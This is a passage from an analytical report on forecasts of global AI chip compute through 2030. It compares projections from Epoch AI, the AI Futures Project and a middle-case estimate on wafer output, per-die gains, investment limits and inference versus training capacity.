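The two forecasts differ more on how much work each chip does. Dividing 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 100 million gives 9 × 10²¹ operations per H100-equivalent. Each would have to sustain 0.57 PFLOP/s to finish in six months. The middle case gives 0.32, mainly because Rubin's utilization is low in FP8. A nine-month run would close most of this gap.

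Epoch AI projected 2 × 10³⁰ to 4 × 10³¹ FLOP a year worldwide. The middle estimate of 5.3 × 10³⁰ is in the lower part of that range.

In 2025, the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, forecast that the world would have 100 million H100-equivalents by December 2027, with yearly growth of 1.65-fold from more chips and 1.35-fold from better ones. The middle case reaches about 120 million by then, although the two estimates may define an H100-equivalent differently.

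| Forecast | Volume growth per year | Improvement per year | Compute growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 1.3–2.0, in dies | 1.28 per watt, plus a one-time doubling from FP8 | Not given as one rate |
| AI Futures Project, 2025 | 1.65, in chips | 1.35 | 2.2 |
| *AI in 2030*, 2025 | Not given separately | Not given separately | 2.3, in installed capacity |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | 1.7, in spending | 1.3 per dollar | 2–3 |
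| Middle case | 1.3, in wafers | 1.4 per die, at 8-bit peak | 1.8, in new capacity |

These forecasters assume that chips improve at similar rates, 1.28-fold and 1.4-fold a year, which compound to 2.7-fold and 3.8-fold over four years. Most of their disagreement about 2030 is about chip volume, which depends on factories and spending. Volume growth of 1.3-fold and 2-fold a year compounds to 2.9-fold and 16-fold over the same period.

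Improvements per dollar also differ from improvements per die. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as Blackwell became the majority of spending. Blackwell's FP8 throughput per die was only 1.26 times the H100's, so a wafer-based forecast that used the gain per dollar would be much too high.

The sceptical case is mainly about investment. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors will not fund a thousandfold expansion all at once. They are more likely to fund a tenfold step and look at the returns before deciding on the next. Each step also takes longer than the last, because larger projects take longer to complete. Compute grows 3.2-fold a year if a tenfold step takes two years, and 2.2-fold if it takes three.

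Epoch AI adds that yearly investment in AI chips and data centers is already approaching $1 trillion. Once the leading developers use most of the world's AI compute, their compute can grow only as fast as the world total. Maintaining their fourfold growth would then require investment to more than double every year, which seems feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

If wafer output stayed at its 2026 level for the rest of the decade, the middle estimate for 2030 would fall by about half, to 2.8 × 10³⁰ FLOP. The supply would still be large because chips would keep accumulating and new designs would keep replacing slower ones.

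### Measured growth in installed compute

Published growth rates for AI compute range from 2.3-fold to sixfold a year, largely because they measure different quantities over different periods.

| What was measured | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| All installed Nvidia compute | Since 2019 | 2.3 |
| Installed compute from all major designers | Since 2022 | 3.3 |
| Total compute sold to date | 2025 | 3 |
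| New compute | 2025 compared with 2024 | 2.7 |
| New compute per quarter | 2023 | 6 |
| New compute per quarter | Since 2024 | 2.5 |

The first two rows come from older Epoch AI data sets. The last two come from its October 2026 analysis, which Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) summarize in *The Epoch Brief*.

Total compute has recently grown faster than yearly sales because the surge of 2023 started from a small base. Working backwards from the 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 gives a total of about 1.7 million at the end of 2023 and 6.7 million a year later, so the total grew almost fourfold in 2024 and threefold in 2025. Even if yearly sales keep growing 2.5-fold, growth in the total will slow to 2.7-fold in 2026 and 2.6-fold in 2027. The 3.3-fold rate reflects the small base in 2023, so extending it to 2030 would overestimate supply.

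The best measured rate for forecasting new supply is 2.5-fold. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Rubin. Growth can also be uneven. Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPU shipments rose about 65% in one quarter, to roughly 800,000 chips, while their total compute doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents because Google moved to faster chips.

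In the middle case, new compute grows 1.8-fold a year, more slowly than this trend. To keep it growing 2.5-fold a year with the same gains per die, TSMC would have to increase AI wafer output 1.8-fold a year instead of 1.3-fold. That would require about 4.6 million AI wafers in 2030, compared with a total leading-edge capacity of 2.9 to 6.6 million. Supply would reach about 1.3 × 10³¹ FLOP, slightly above the combined range.

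The recent rate is therefore a poor guide to 2030 unless factories expand much faster than they have. It may be a better guide to the next two years, because Rubin is about to replace Blackwell in most of Nvidia's output, and each Rubin die has 3.5 times the peak 8-bit performance of a Blackwell die.

### Why inference capacity grew faster

In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that the world's 8-bit compute had grown 2.6-fold in a year, while its capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold. Both figures cover the same chips, so the inference work done per unit of peak FLOP/s grew 1.8-fold.

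The agent figure uses an index that Li developed in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. The index adds memory and communication between chips to the usual count of operations. Generating text depends more on these two factors than training does, so inference capacity can rise even when peak FLOP/s stays the same.

Blackwell's growing share probably explains much of the difference. From the H100 to the B300, memory capacity rose 3.6-fold, and the NVLink domain grew from eight GPUs to 72. Memory bandwidth rose 2.4-fold, about as much as FP8 throughput, so bandwidth alone would not produce a gap.

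Pretraining gains less from these changes, so a forecast of training compute should start from the 2.6-fold figure. Using 4.6 instead would overstate growth by a factor of 1.8 after one year and 3 after two.

Demand for inference could still reduce the compute left for training. Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to generate them. If developers responded by cutting training's share of the world's compute from 30% to 20%, the middle estimate for training would fall from 1.6 × 10³⁰ to 1.1 × 10³⁰ FLOP. This loss would be larger than the loss from a one-year delay to both Feynman and its successor.
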